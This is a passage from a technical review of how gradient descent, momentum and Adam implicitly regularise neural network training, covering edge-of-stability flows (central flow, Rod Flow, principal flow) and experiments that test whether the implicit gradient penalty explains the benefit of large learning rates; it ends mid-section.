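During most of training, a step that lowers the loss also tends to raise the sharpness. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, describe this progressive sharpening as a negative alignment between the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the sharpness. They trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.02. The sharpness reached 2/η = 100 after about 2,200 steps and then hovered there, while the loss kept falling, with many short rises. Jeremy Cohen and others had documented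 this behaviour, called the edge of stability, across many networks in 2021. Nobody has fully explained why networks sharpen.

A smaller learning rate η usually only delays the edge of stability, because it raises the threshold 2/η and the sharpness climbs further. To avoid the edge, 2/η must exceed the highest sharpness that training would otherwise reach. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that taking η → 0, the usual limit for deriving gradient flow, therefore excludes the edge of stability.

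The first-order modified loss cannot reproduce this behaviour at any η. Along its flow, L changes at the rate

−Σᵢ (1 + ηλᵢ/2)gᵢ²,

where gᵢ is the gradient's component along the eigenvector with curvature λᵢ. This is never positive unless some curvature lies below −2/η, so a spike in the loss would need strong negative curvature. In the steep directions where gradient descent becomes unstable, nothing changes at 2/η. The factor 1 + ηλ/2 passes smoothly through 2, and the flow still converges to minima that would repel gradient descent.

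A valley with two parameters shows the difference. Let

L = ½sz² − 0.02s,

where s is the position along the floor and z the distance from it. The curvature across the valley is s, and the second term pulls the parameters towards larger s, which builds in progressive sharpening. With η = 0.1, the threshold 2/η is 20. From s = 20 and z = 0.2, the gradient is zero along the valley and 4 across it, so gradient descent jumps to z = −0.2 and back, and s stays at 20. Flow on the first-order modified loss goes to the floor instead and then moves along it at a speed of 0.02. After 1,000 steps' worth of time it has reached a curvature of about 22, and it never stops sharpening.

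In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) ran the same comparison on a convolutional network with η = 0.01. Below the threshold, gradient flow already matched gradient descent well, and the modified flow matched it better. At the edge of stability, both moved far away from gradient descent. Most of the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow arose there, because the oscillations have an effect that the modified loss leaves out.

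### The principal flow

Rosca and colleagues extend backward error analysis past ηλ = 1 by summing part of the series before using it. They keep every term that contains only first and second derivatives of L. Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, the sum gives a velocity of

(ln(1 − ηλ)/(ηλ)) × the gradient's component.

This principal flow is exact on quadratics. When ηλ > 1, the logarithm's argument is negative, so the logarithm becomes the complex number ln(ηλ − 1) + iπ.

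Complex values let the flow go around the minimum instead of through it. At ηλ = 1.5, a flow that starts at θ = 1 passes through 0.71i halfway through the step and arrives at −0.5, where gradient descent lands. The real part of the velocity changes direction at ηλ = 2, so the flow gets closer to the minimum below that value and moves away from it above. The principal flow therefore has the same stability threshold as gradient descent.

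The principal flow, however, generally has no surrogate objective. Rosca and colleagues note that one cannot always write it as the gradient of a real-valued loss. Following it exactly also requires every eigenvalue of the Hessian at each step, which restricted full simulations to small networks. On a small network with two inputs and random labels, the principal flow tracked gradient descent better than the other flows over a few steps. Over more steps, its error built up when the sharpness exceeded 2/η, probably because its parameters, unlike on a quadratic, do not return to real values after each step.

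For a larger VGG image classifier on CIFAR-10, they predicted only the gradient's component along the sharpest direction, one step ahead. At ηλ = 2.1, for example, the principal flow multiplies this component by −1.1, gradient flow by 0.12 and the first-order modified flow by 0.01. The principal flow's predictions were the closest of the three, but were less accurate at high learning rates when the component was large. On a small network at the edge of stability, the principal flow also predicted the rises in the loss that the other two flows missed.

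The principal flow explains how instability starts better than how it ends, because it leaves out the third derivatives that the return to stability depends on. On the banana function, a standard test problem with a curved valley, the principal flow stopped following gradient descent at sharpness far above 2/η. Adding back one third-derivative term, −(η²/12)∇³L[g,g] from the second-order correction, reproduced the general path.

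### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian and colleagues start from those third derivatives. Let λ₁ be the sharpness, u its eigenvector and z the displacement along u. The gradient at the displaced point is

∇L(θ + zu) = g + zλ₁u + ½z²∇λ₁ + …

The second term makes gradient descent jump back and forth across the valley. The third term has the same sign on both sides because z is squared, so every step also moves the parameters towards lower sharpness. The drift from minibatch noise also came from squared displacement, but here the instability causes the displacement.

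Let y = λ₁ − 2/η be the excess sharpness, α = −g·∇λ₁ the strength of progressive sharpening, and β = ‖∇λ₁‖². To leading order, one step gives

new z = −(1 + ηy)z,

new y = y + η(α − ½βz²).

While z is small, the sharpness rises at a steady rate. Once y is positive, z grows exponentially. When |z| exceeds √(2α/β), the sharpness starts to fall. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, z shrinks and the cycle begins again. When the changes are slow, these equations reduce to the Lotka–Volterra model of predator and prey populations, which also cycle.

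In the example valley, α = 0.02 and β = 1, so the two forces balance at |z| = 0.2. A run that starts nearer the floor, at z = 0.02 and s = 20, overshoots. Its sharpness climbs to about 20.3, z grows to about 0.5, and the sharpness then falls to about 19.7.

The surrogate objective here is to minimise L subject to the constraint λ₁ ≤ 2/η. Damian and colleagues also require the gradient to have no component along u at the allowed points. They compare gradient descent with projected gradient descent, which takes an ordinary step and then moves to the nearest allowed point. They prove that the equations above, with coefficients that can change during training, predict how far gradient descent deviates from the constrained path, with an error smaller than the deviation. The loss under gradient descent is higher than on that path by about z²/η.

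Their proof covers on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, the same order as the length of one cycle. It assumes progressive sharpening, bounds on the higher derivatives and only one unstable direction. In practice, more eigenvalues tend to reach 2/η one after another, and the motion then becomes much more chaotic.

They tested the predictions on a fully connected network and a convolutional network, both trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and on a two-layer transformer that classified sentence sentiment. All three used squared error. The equations closely matched the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the constrained path. Gradient descent stayed near that path throughout training, while gradient flow moved steadily away from gradient descent. With logistic loss, the bound on the fourth derivatives sometimes failed, and accurate predictions needed a more general version of the equations.

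### Central flows

Cohen and colleagues do not try to follow each cycle. They average over the oscillations and ask what path the average takes. The term linear in z averages to zero, but z² has a positive average σ², so the averaged parameters follow

dθ/dt = −(∇L + ½σ²∇λ₁).

This is the central flow when one direction is unstable. They fix σ² by requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η, which gives

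σ² = 2α/β.

In the example valley σ² is 0.04, the square of the amplitude 0.2 at which the forces balance. The average of z² is the same for larger cycles, because α − ½βz² must average to zero over any cycle that returns the sharpness to its starting value. The average path therefore doesn't depend on the details of the oscillation.

Substituting σ² into the flow removes the part of −∇L that would raise the sharpness. The surrogate is again L with the constraint λ₁ ≤ 2/η, but the path is now continuous. When the sharpness is below 2/η, the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. With several unstable directions, a covariance matrix replaces σ². It must keep every Hessian eigenvalue at or below 2/η and allow oscillations only along directions whose eigenvalues have reached 2/η. These conditions determine the matrix uniquely.

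L never rises along the central flow, even though the measured training loss does. The oscillations add an average of σ²/η to the loss (in general, the trace of the covariance divided by η), because the actual parameters are on the valley walls while their average is near the floor. In the example, the loss is −0.4 on the floor and the oscillation adds 0.4, so the training loss stays at 0. The learning rate sets both the speed along this path and how sharp a region the path can enter.

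The experiments covered six architectures: a convolutional network, a ResNet, a vision transformer, an LSTM, a sequence transformer and a Mamba model. The image models trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the sequence models on sorting short lists of numbers. Gradient descent generally stayed close to the central flow, and much closer to it than to gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss and the size of the oscillations in each unstable direction. In a vision transformer with three unstable directions, the motion looked erratic, but its averages matched the predicted variances.

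The fit gets worse as the learning rate increases and after very large spikes, and it does so more often with cross-entropy loss than with squared error. The fit also depends on smoothness. When Cohen and colleagues gradually changed a network's activation function from the smooth GeLU to ReLU, the error grew faster the closer the function came to ReLU. Even very close to ReLU, the flow still predicted the overall loss curve.

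The derivation of the central flow is informal, and the evidence for the flow is mainly experimental. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* derives it by a perturbation argument, and lists the meaning of the "local" time average among the steps that the original derivation left open. The central flow also holds the sharpness exactly at 2/η, so it cannot show the initial overshoot. *Edge Flow* (2026) gives the amplitude of the oscillation its own differential equation. The amplitude then lags behind the sharpness, which produces the overshoot and the damped oscillation that follows. On a convolutional network with squared error, both flows matched gradient descent well, and their parameters were closer to each other than to those of gradient descent.

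### Rod Flow

Regis and Chewi return to backward error analysis, treating two consecutive iterates as the ends of a rod with centre θ̄ and half-length vector δ. At the edge of stability, δ changes sign at every step, but θ̄ and the matrix δδᵀ change slowly, so they apply the analysis to these two quantities and follow them with differential equations.

The centre moves according to the average gradient at the two ends, plus the usual first-order correction. In terms of the average loss

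A(θ̄) = ½[L(θ̄ + δ) + L(θ̄ − δ)],

its equation is

dθ̄/dt = −∇[A + (η/4)‖∇A‖²],

where the derivatives treat δ as fixed. The implicit gradient penalty therefore survives at the edge of stability, but it applies to the loss averaged over the ends of the rod. This surrogate changes during training because δ has its own equation. When δ is small, A is close to L and the ordinary modified loss returns.

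On a parabola with the centre at the minimum, the rod shrinks if λ < 2/η and grows if λ > 2/η. Regis and Chewi then add a term that flattens the walls,

L = ½λθ² − ¼qθ⁴,

and find a stable rod with squared half-length (λ − 2/η)/q. For λ = 25, q = 500 and η = 0.1, this gives a half-length of 0.1, and gradient descent does alternate between θ = 0.1 and θ = −0.1. The sharpness at the centre remains 25, above the threshold of 20. Only the average curvature between the two ends equals 20. A strict limit on sharpness at the centre fails in this case, because the walls flatten within the range of the oscillation. Cohen and colleagues list this kind of higher-order effect among the failures of the central flow.

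On the two-parameter loss √(1 + x²y²), Rod Flow tracked gradient descent more precisely than the central flow did. Regis and Chewi also tested a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer, and on these both flows stayed orders of magnitude closer to gradient descent than gradient flow did. Rod Flow was more accurate than the central flow on the convolutional network and somewhat less accurate on the other two. Regis and Chewi started every flow only after gradient descent had settled at the edge of stability, so the comparison leaves out the turbulent onset, whose sudden jumps are hard for any differential equation to follow.

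### Penalty or constraint?

The penalty (η/4)‖∇L‖² acts at any sharpness but weakens as the gradient shrinks. The constraint λ₁ ≤ 2/η acts only once the sharpness λ₁ reaches 2/η, and then as strongly as needed to enforce the limit. Unlike the penalty, it can therefore rule out minima. Gradient descent does not generally settle at a minimum with sharpness above 2/η, however small the gradient is nearby.

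In the earlier runs of the two-parameter model from (2.8, 3.5), the initial sharpness is 29.2. At η = 0.025 the initial ηλ is 0.73, and gradient descent ends at a somewhat flatter minimum than gradient flow. The penalty predicts the direction of this shift correctly. The constraint allows a sharpness of up to 80, so it never applies and predicts no difference. At η = 0.1 the initial ηλ is 2.9, and neither description is reliable. The run starts outside the region where the penalty is accurate, and Cohen and colleagues claim accuracy for the central flow only when training starts below the threshold.

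For the networks that Cohen and colleagues tested, the penalty improves an already good approximation before the edge of stability, and the constraint accounts for most of what happens afterwards. They leave the penalty out of the central flow for simplicity. The penalty is still needed to work out how a finite step changes a conserved quantity early in training, but the constraint is the better choice for predicting the path of a long full-batch run.

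An *explicit* penalty also changes the constraint. Gradient descent on L + μ‖∇L‖² becomes unstable on a quadratic when

λ(1 + 2μλ) > 2/η,

which happens at a lower sharpness than without the penalty. Cohen and colleagues trained a convolutional network with η = 0.01 and μ = 0.01, the value that the implicit penalty would have at η = 0.04. The sharpness levelled off near 78, as the formula predicts, instead of at 200. Plain gradient descent at η = 0.04 would have a threshold of 50. Barrett and Dherin used explicit penalties as a control for the implicit one, but at ordinary learning rates such an experiment also tightens the limit on sharpness, and its outcome may come from either effect.

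None of these replacements yet covers minibatch training, where full-batch sharpness usually levels off below 2/η. Cohen and colleagues doubt that SGD necessarily oscillates around any deterministic path in parameter space. Damian and colleagues suggest that the levelling off is linked to the logarithmic regulariser for label noise, which grows without limit as the sharpness approaches 2/η. The regulariser would push the sharpness down before it reached 2/η, and the sharpness would settle where this push balances progressive sharpening.

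## How do momentum and Adam change the modified loss?

Momentum strengthens the implicit penalty on the gradient. Adam, with its usual settings, instead makes it harder for the gradient to shrink. Both effects arise mainly because these optimisers keep using old gradients, which were computed at earlier parameter values.

Heavy-ball momentum, the standard form, makes the update

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηg(θₖ) + β(θₖ − θₖ₋₁),

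where β, often 0.9, sets how much of the last step carries over. Written out in full, the step is −η times the sum g(θₖ) + βg(θₖ₋₁) + β²g(θₖ₋₂) + …. If the gradient hardly changes, the weights add up to 1/(1 − β), so momentum acts like gradient descent with an effective learning rate of η/(1 − β).

The heavy-ball step from a given θ depends on the path the parameters took to reach it, so we can't match a single step to a short flow as we can for plain gradient descent. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Heavy-Ball Momentum Method in Continuous Time and Discretization Error Analysis*, call the one-step analysis unreliable for this reason.

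### Replacing memory with a correction

Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, remove the memory first. They replace every past position in the update by the current one and then correct for the difference. To leading order each recent heavy-ball step was −ηg/(1 − β), so k steps ago the parameters were at

θₙ₋ₖ ≈ θₙ + kηg/(1 − β),

and the gradient there was about g + kηHg/(1 − β). Weighting these gradients by βᵏ and adding them up gives the step

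−(η/(1 − β)) × [g + (ηβ/(1 − β)²) Hg].

Since Hg is half the gradient of ‖∇L‖², this is a plain gradient descent step, with learning rate η/(1 − β), on the loss

L + (ηβ/(2(1 − β)²)) ‖∇L‖².

The same method works for any optimiser whose updates are smooth enough and whose dependence on old positions decays fast enough. Over a fixed training time, the memoryless version stays within order η² of the original.

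Adding the usual finite-step penalty, a quarter of the learning rate, gives a total coefficient of

(η/(1 − β)) × [β/(2(1 − β)) + ¼] = (η/(4(1 − β))) × (1 + β)/(1 − β).

Ghosh, Lyu and colleagues had already derived this total in *Implicit regularization in Heavy-ball momentum accelerated stochastic gradient descent* (2023) by matching heavy-ball to a flow whose formula changes at every step. Gradient descent at the same effective learning rate has the coefficient η/(4(1 − β)). Momentum therefore multiplies the penalty by (1 + β)/(1 − β), which is 19 at β = 0.9, and memory contributes 18 of that 19. For Nesterov momentum, a common variant that gives the newest gradient extra weight, Cattaneo and Shigida's memory correction leads to a factor of 17.2.

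The penalty takes time to build up. The first heavy-ball step is an ordinary gradient descent step, and at β = 0.9 Ghosh and colleagues' correction has reached only 47% of its final size by the twentieth step. Gradients are often largest at the start, so over a short run the effective factor may be much less than 19.

### The factor of 19 on a parabola

On L = ½λθ², heavy-ball satisfies

θₖ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ)θₖ − βθₖ₋₁.

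For small ηλ, once the start-up effects fade, each step multiplies θ by r, the larger root of r² − (1 + β − ηλ)r + β = 0. If h is the effective learning rate, gradient flow run for time h multiplies θ by the same factor on a parabola of curvature −ln(r)/h. The table compares this curvature with that of plain gradient descent for λ = 1 and β = 0.9.

| Effective learning rate | Curvature, gradient descent | Curvature, heavy-ball | Ratio of the increases over 1 |
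|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0005 | 1.0097 | 19.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.0050 | 1.1189 | 23.6 |
| 0.02 | 1.0101 | 1.3421 | 33.8 |

The ratio approaches 19 as the learning rate falls. It grows quickly as the learning rate rises because momentum increases the later corrections even more. In the second-order flow that Lyu and colleagues derive, the next correction on a quadratic is (1 + 4β + β²)/(1 − β)² times the one for gradient descent, which is 541 times at β = 0.9.

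The description fails completely at ηλ = (1 − √β)², which is only 0.0026 at β = 0.9. Above this value the two roots are complex, and θ oscillates through the minimum. Cattaneo and Shigida prove in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* that this limit is sharp. Below it, heavy-ball started from rest takes exactly the steps of gradient descent on a sequence of losses, one per step, even with minibatches. Above it, for some parabolas, no update rule that depends only on the current position can reproduce heavy-ball's steps from every starting point.

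Heavy-ball converges on a parabola for ηλ up to 2(1 + β), which is 3.8 when β = 0.9. This limit is about 1,400 times the value of ηλ above which the modified loss no longer describes training, compared with 2 times for plain gradient descent.

*Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* gives a stronger result for full batches when η is small enough. With the right initial velocity, heavy-ball momentum is exactly gradient descent on a fixed modified loss. From any other initial velocity, it approaches that behaviour exponentially fast. The modified loss has the same critical points as L, with the same number of directions of positive, negative and zero curvature at each. Full-batch momentum therefore leaves the minima where they are, as finite steps do, and can only change which one training reaches.

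The next term of this loss is (η²β(1 + β)/(2(1 − β)⁴)) gᵀHg. The second-order correction from memory is therefore a gradient, while the one from finite steps generally is not. But converting the resulting gradient descent steps into a flow brings the non-gradient terms back, so heavy-ball, like plain gradient descent, follows *gradient flow* on a modified loss only to first order in η.

### A stronger penalty and a looser constraint

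At the edge of stability, full-batch heavy-ball keeps the sharpness near 2(1 + β)/η, as Ghosh and colleagues note. At equal effective learning rates, this limit is (1 + β)/(1 − β) times the limit for gradient descent, or 19 times for β = 0.9. Momentum strengthens the penalty by the same factor. If the limit matters more than the penalty in long full-batch runs, momentum should allow sharper solutions, although the modified loss alone suggests flatter ones.

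Ghosh and colleagues tested the penalty on the two-parameter model, starting at (2.8, 3.4) with an effective learning rate of 0.01. As they raised β from 0 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the runs ended at minima with smaller and smaller norms, as predicted. However, if the target is 0.6, as in Barrett and Dherin's version, the initial sharpness is about 28. For β = 0.9, ηλ is then 0.028, ten times the limit above, so the experiment can't confirm the size of the effect.

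They also trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on 1,000 MNIST digits with full batches. Without momentum, the best test accuracy over all learning rates tried was 95.72%, and the best with momentum at η = 0.1 was 96.22%. Raising β at a fixed η also raises the effective learning rate, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

A second set of runs, on CIFAR images with batches of 640, did hold the effective learning rate fixed at 0.1. As β rose from 0.3 to 0.8, CIFAR-10 accuracy increased from 85.1% to 88.6% for a DenseNet and from 78.7% to 82.4% for ResNet-18. The standard deviation over the last five epochs and three seeds fell from 5.4 to 0.7 points for the DenseNet and from 9.3 to 0.4 for ResNet-18. Part of the accuracy gain may reflect steadier final epochs.

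### Momentum with minibatches

With minibatches, momentum amplifies only one of the two penalties. Rescaled to the effective learning rate, the averaged formula of Ghosh and colleagues becomes, for batches much smaller than the dataset,

L + (η/(4(1 − β))) × [((1 + β)/(1 − β)) ‖∇L‖² + Γ/B].

The variance penalty is the same as for plain SGD at that learning rate. Ghosh and colleagues write that momentum's regularisation remains about 1/(1 − β) times stronger after the adjustment, but by their formula this is true only of the full-gradient part. Momentum should therefore have nearly the same average effect as a larger learning rate when batches are small and Γ/B dominates.

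The formula comes from averaging the corrected losses of single steps, which can give the wrong mean position when batches are independent. For shuffled data, however, counting pairs of batches over an epoch, as for SGD without momentum, confirms the formula's two coefficients if the epoch is much longer than the optimiser's memory and mη/(1 − β) is small.

### Adam's two memories

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient, with coefficient β₁, and another of its squared gradient, with coefficient β₂. Each step is −η times the first average divided by the square root of the second. A small constant ε, added under the root here but outside it in the original version, prevents division by zero. The common defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, and setting β₁ = 0 gives an older method, RMSProp. When gradients change slowly and ε is negligible,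 every parameter moves by about η per step, whatever the size of its gradient.

As Adam moves down a valley, old gradients are larger than the current one. Including them in the numerator of the update lengthens the step, as in heavy-ball, while including their squares in the denominator shortens it. With the default settings, the numerator averages over about ten steps and the denominator over about a thousand, so the net effect is a shorter step.

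Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, turn this into a formula using the perturbed one-norm of the gradient,

‖g‖₁,ε = Σᵢ √(gᵢ² + ε),

which for ε = 0 is the sum of the absolute values of the components. For full batches, after the first steps, Adam follows

dθⱼ/dt = −(gⱼ + cⱼ)/√(gⱼ² + ε),

where the correction cⱼ is

(η/2) × [(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) − ((1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂)) × gⱼ²/(gⱼ² + ε)] × ∂ⱼ‖g‖₁,ε.

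Adam penalises the norm when the square bracket is positive. When the bracket is negative, the correction works against reducing the norm, an effect Cattaneo and colleagues call anti-regularisation. The table gives the bracket's value.

| β₁ and β₂ | gⱼ much larger than √ε | gⱼ = √ε | gⱼ much smaller than √ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.999 | −1,980 | −980.5 | +19 |
| 0.9 and 0.95 | −20 | −0.5 | +19 |
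| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 | +9.5 | +19 |
| 0.95 and 0.9 | +20 | +29.5 | +39 |
| 0 and 0.999 (RMSProp) | −1,998 | −998.5 | +1 |

The first column applies during most of training, and the last can apply late, once the gradients are tiny. Adam then divides every component by the same constant √ε, which makes it heavy-ball momentum with an effective learning rate of η/√ε, and the factor of 19 applies again. With the default β₁ and β₂, the sign changes where |gⱼ| is about a tenth of √ε, or 10⁻⁵ for ε = 10⁻⁸.

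When ε is negligible, the numerator gⱼ + cⱼ is the gradient of a modified loss, L plus a multiple of the ordinary one-norm. But Adam divides each component by that component's size, so its path is generally not gradient flow on this modified loss.

The approximation can also be inaccurate at the default settings. For L = ½λθ² and a parameter that has been approaching zero at a steady η = 10⁻⁴ per step, the correction shortens the step by about 10% at θ = 1, close to what the two running averages actually give. At θ = 0.1, the correction would shorten the step by 99%, but the averages shorten it by about 55%. The formula assumes that the gradient changes little over the denominator's memory of about a thousand steps, and here θ moves by 0.1 in that time.

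Cattaneo and colleagues prove that the flow stays within order η² of Adam over a fixed training time, but the constant in the bound grows without limit as ε goes to zero. For very small ε, the proof may therefore cover only learning rates too small to be useful.

### Tests with full batches

Cattaneo and colleagues first tested the approximation on a network with about 100,000 parameters, trained on 10,000 MNIST images for 100 epochs with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻⁶. They used the memoryless update because solving the flow numerically would itself require finite steps. The largest difference in any weight between the corrected trajectory and Adam's stayed small throughout. In a two-parameter model with loss ½(3/2 − 2ab)², raising β₁ moved the path towards regions with a smaller one-norm, and raising β₂ moved it away from them.

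They then trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch Adam for at least 2,000 to 3,000 epochs, with ε = 10⁻⁸. Raising β₂ with β₁ fixed at 0.99 increased the norm and lowered test accuracy, averaged over five seeds. Raising β₁ with β₂ fixed at 0.999 reduced the norm and improved test accuracy, averaged over three seeds. A simple convolutional network and a vision transformer behaved similarly.

All these results agree in direction with the formula, but they exclude settings where β₁ and β₂ are far apart. In those settings, Adam's loss tends to spike and a smooth flow is unlikely to follow it. Changing either coefficient also changes when Adam becomes unstable, so the correction may not be the only cause of these results.

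### AdamW and Lion

AdamW is Adam with weight decay applied separately: each step also shrinks every parameter by a factor of 1 − ηw, where w is the decay coefficient. In their 2025 paper on memory, Cattaneo and Shigida find that, for negligible ε, memory adds to the loss

η × [β₁/(1 − β₁) − β₂/(1 − β₂)] × [‖g‖₁ + w(gᵀθ − L)].

The first bracket is −990 for the default settings, so memory anti-regularises AdamW as well. The term with w appears because weight decay also helped move the weights from their past positions to the current one.

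Lion, an optimiser found by evolutionary search, blends the current gradient with a running average of old ones and keeps only the sign of each component. A slightly outdated gradient usually has the same sign as a fresh one, so memory usually leaves the step unchanged. To apply their theorem, Cattaneo and Shigida replace the sign with a smooth function. The correction due to memory vanishes as this function approaches the true sign, as long as the gradient component is not close to zero. They suggest that this partly explains reports that Lion generalises better than AdamW on several tasks.

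The argument is weakest where gradient components keep changing sign, as when training oscillates across a valley. The smoothed sign is very steep near zero, so the correction becomes large. The paper gives a derivation here but does not test it by training networks.

### How batch size changes the effect

Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, extend the analysis to shuffled minibatches. They remove the memory, average the correction over all shuffles, and expand it to second order in the gradient noise. This leaves the full-batch term and five noise terms, of which they keep two. They also assume that every parameter has the same ratio of noise to signal,

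s = Γ/(B‖∇L‖²).

Under these assumptions, with β₁ fixed at 0.9, raising β₂ weakens the penalty on the one-norm when s is below about ½ and strengthens it when s is above. With β₂ fixed at 0.999, raising β₁ strengthens the penalty when s is below about 1 and weakens it above. The effects therefore reverse near batch sizes of 2Γ/‖∇L‖² for β₂ and Γ/‖∇L‖² for β₁. At the second batch size, the two penalties of shuffled SGD are also about equal. Cattaneo and Shigida conclude that the defaults, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, suit small batches, and that β₁ = β₂ is a better first choice for large ones.

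The one-norm of the gradient can serve as a proxy for a kind of sharpness, defined as the largest rise in the loss when each parameter moves by at most a small distance. Like the squared-gradient penalty, this proxy is zero at every minimum, so it cannot be used to rank minima.

The first test trained Transformer-XL, a language model with about 55 million parameters, on the small WikiText-2 dataset until it overfitted. With β₁ = 0.9 and small batches, a larger β₂ mostly improved the best validation score, but this trend gradually reversed as the batch size grew. The trend in β₁, with β₂ fixed at 0.999, also largely reversed.

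The second test used a Llama 3 model with 280 million parameters, trained with AdamW on 25 billion tokens of web text without repeating data. Cattaneo and Shigida compared batches of 64 and 1,024 sequences, with the same total number of tokens. The effect of β₂ on the validation loss, the sharpness and the one-norm again reversed between the two batch sizes.

The experiments support the reversal better than the derivation does. For β₂ close to 1, the running average of squared gradients settles near gⱼ²(1 + s). If we keep this expression whole, under the same assumptions, noise multiplies the β₁ part of the correction by 1/(1 + s) and the β₂ part by 1/(1 + s)². To first order in s, these factors are 1 − s and 1 − 2s, which reach zero at s = 1 and s = ½, where the theory predicts the reversals. The full factors stay positive, so on this calculation noise weakens both effects of memory without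 reversing either. The observed reversal may therefore come from the terms that Cattaneo and Shigida left out, or from something outside the expansion. They describe their predictions as directional and warn that the expansion may be inaccurate for very small batches.

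## Does the extra term explain why large learning rates and small batches generalise better?

The extra term probably explains part of the benefit, at least for some image classifiers. Adding it to the loss as an explicit penalty can recover test accuracy that training loses at a small learning rate. But the experiments that try to remove the implicit penalty also change other things, such as the number of updates or the range of stable learning rates, so they do not show how much of the benefit comes from the penalty.

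A complete case that the correction explains the benefit of a large learning rate needs three results: the correction is present in the updates of real networks, adding it to the loss reproduces the benefit, and removing it makes the benefit disappear.

### Measuring the coefficient

Rudoler and colleagues measured the coefficient of the full-batch penalty. From a given point, they compared one gradient descent step with gradient flow over the same time η. To second order, the flow ends at θ − ηg + ½η²Hg, so the gap between the two endpoints, divided by η, should be (η/2)Hg. They also computed Hg and found the number c for which 2cHg best fitted this scaled gap, which in theory is η/4.

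Following the flow with many small Euler steps would introduce a smaller version of the error being measured. The experiment instead used a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which combines gradients from several points within each step.

Rudoler and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of 50 to 1,600 units to classify MNIST digits, using learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. They used tanh units because Hg requires second derivatives. After training on 10,000 images with batches of 128, they took the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, ran five full-batch steps from it and fitted c. They plotted pc against Barrett and Dherin's regularisation rate, ηp/4. They call the comparison a calibration check on their method and say it does not prove that the penalty explains test accuracy.

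That caution is right. For small η, the match follows from a Taylor series that holds at any point of any smooth loss, regardless of how training reached that point. For larger η, the match should get worse. On a parabola, the same fit gives 97% of η/4 at ηλ = 0.1, 74% at ηλ = 1 and 57% at ηλ = 2. The plot is not very sensitive to such errors, because ηp/4 ranges from about 6 to over a million across the settings, and p is a factor on both axes. The five steps also use full batches, so they cannot reveal the variance penalty.

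Even a well-defined fit may not capture the effect of a training method. Rudoler and colleagues fitted a penalty on squared weights to ten networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They then retrained the networks from the same initial weights, with the fitted penalty in place of dropout. Median test accuracy was 97.85% with the penalty, 98.35% with dropout and 97.86% with neither, so the penalty reproduced none of dropout's benefit. It had also matched the gradients poorly when it was fitted.

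### When to compare the gradients

Barrett and Dherin looked for the penalty's effects. On MNIST, larger learning rates went with smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. They measured each run when its test accuracy was highest.

Choosing this moment uses the test set to pick the checkpoint, which makes the test accuracies slightly too high. More seriously, runs can reach their peak test accuracy at different training losses. Gradients shrink as the training loss approaches zero, so a run that peaks late will tend to have a smaller gradient with or without a penalty.

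Barrett and Dherin's prediction concerns the squared gradient relative to the loss, and dividing the first by the second removes part of the problem. But this ratio also falls during ordinary training. For example, if L = ½(10u² + 0.1v²) and training starts at u = v = 1, ‖∇L‖²/L is initially 19.8. Gradient flow has no implicit penalty, yet it soon shrinks the steep u component and the ratio drops to 0.2. After a fixed number of steps, a run with a larger learning rate has gone further along this path, so it tends to have a smaller ratio.

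A better comparison stops each run after the same total time (η times the number of steps). Gradient flow would then reach the same point for every learning rate, so any difference must come from finite steps or minibatches. Barrett and Dherin also made this comparison, for networks with 400 units per layer and batches of 32. After enough training, the ratio was still smaller at larger learning rates.

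This is the best of their measurements, but it does not isolate the effect of the penalty. With batches of 32, gradient noise also depends on the learning rate. Where training reaches the edge of stability, the limit on sharpness falls as η rises, which would also reduce slopes near the solution.

They again found that larger learning rates gave smaller gradients and better test accuracy when they trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 512 and learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2.

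### How to compute an explicit penalty

A direct way to test the penalty is to train at a small learning rate and add μ‖∇L‖² to the loss. The gradient of this penalty is 2μHg, which involves second derivatives. Smith and colleagues estimate that differentiating such a penalty usually takes five to ten times as much compute as ordinary training.

A finite difference is cheaper. Moving a small distance δ along g changes the gradient by about δHg, so

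Hg ≈ (∇L(θ + δg) − ∇L(θ))/δ.

With δ = 2μ, the gradient of the whole penalised loss is approximately ∇L(θ + 2μg), which is the ordinary gradient at a point slightly uphill. The implicit penalty has μ = η/4, so flow on the modified loss approximately follows the ordinary gradient from half a step further uphill, much as gradient descent keeps using the gradient from the start of its step.

In ReLU networks, the two methods can give different results because automatic differentiation computes only the curvature between kinks, while a finite difference also includes any jump in the gradient between its two points. Two experiments with nominally the same penalty may therefore train on slightly different objectives.

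### Replacing a large learning rate

Barrett and Dherin added the full-gradient penalty to ResNet-18 training on CIFAR-10 and gained more than 12 points of test accuracy. They intended this as a control, because they would have doubted that the implicit penalty helped if the explicit one had not. A gain that large means accuracy was below 88% without the penalty, whereas Das and colleagues reached 94.2% on the same dataset with a smaller network and a well-tuned recipe. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can improve a weak training run, but not that it explains why a good one succeeds.

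Smith and colleagues ran a more informative test with the minibatch penalty. They trained on

L + (c/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ‖²,

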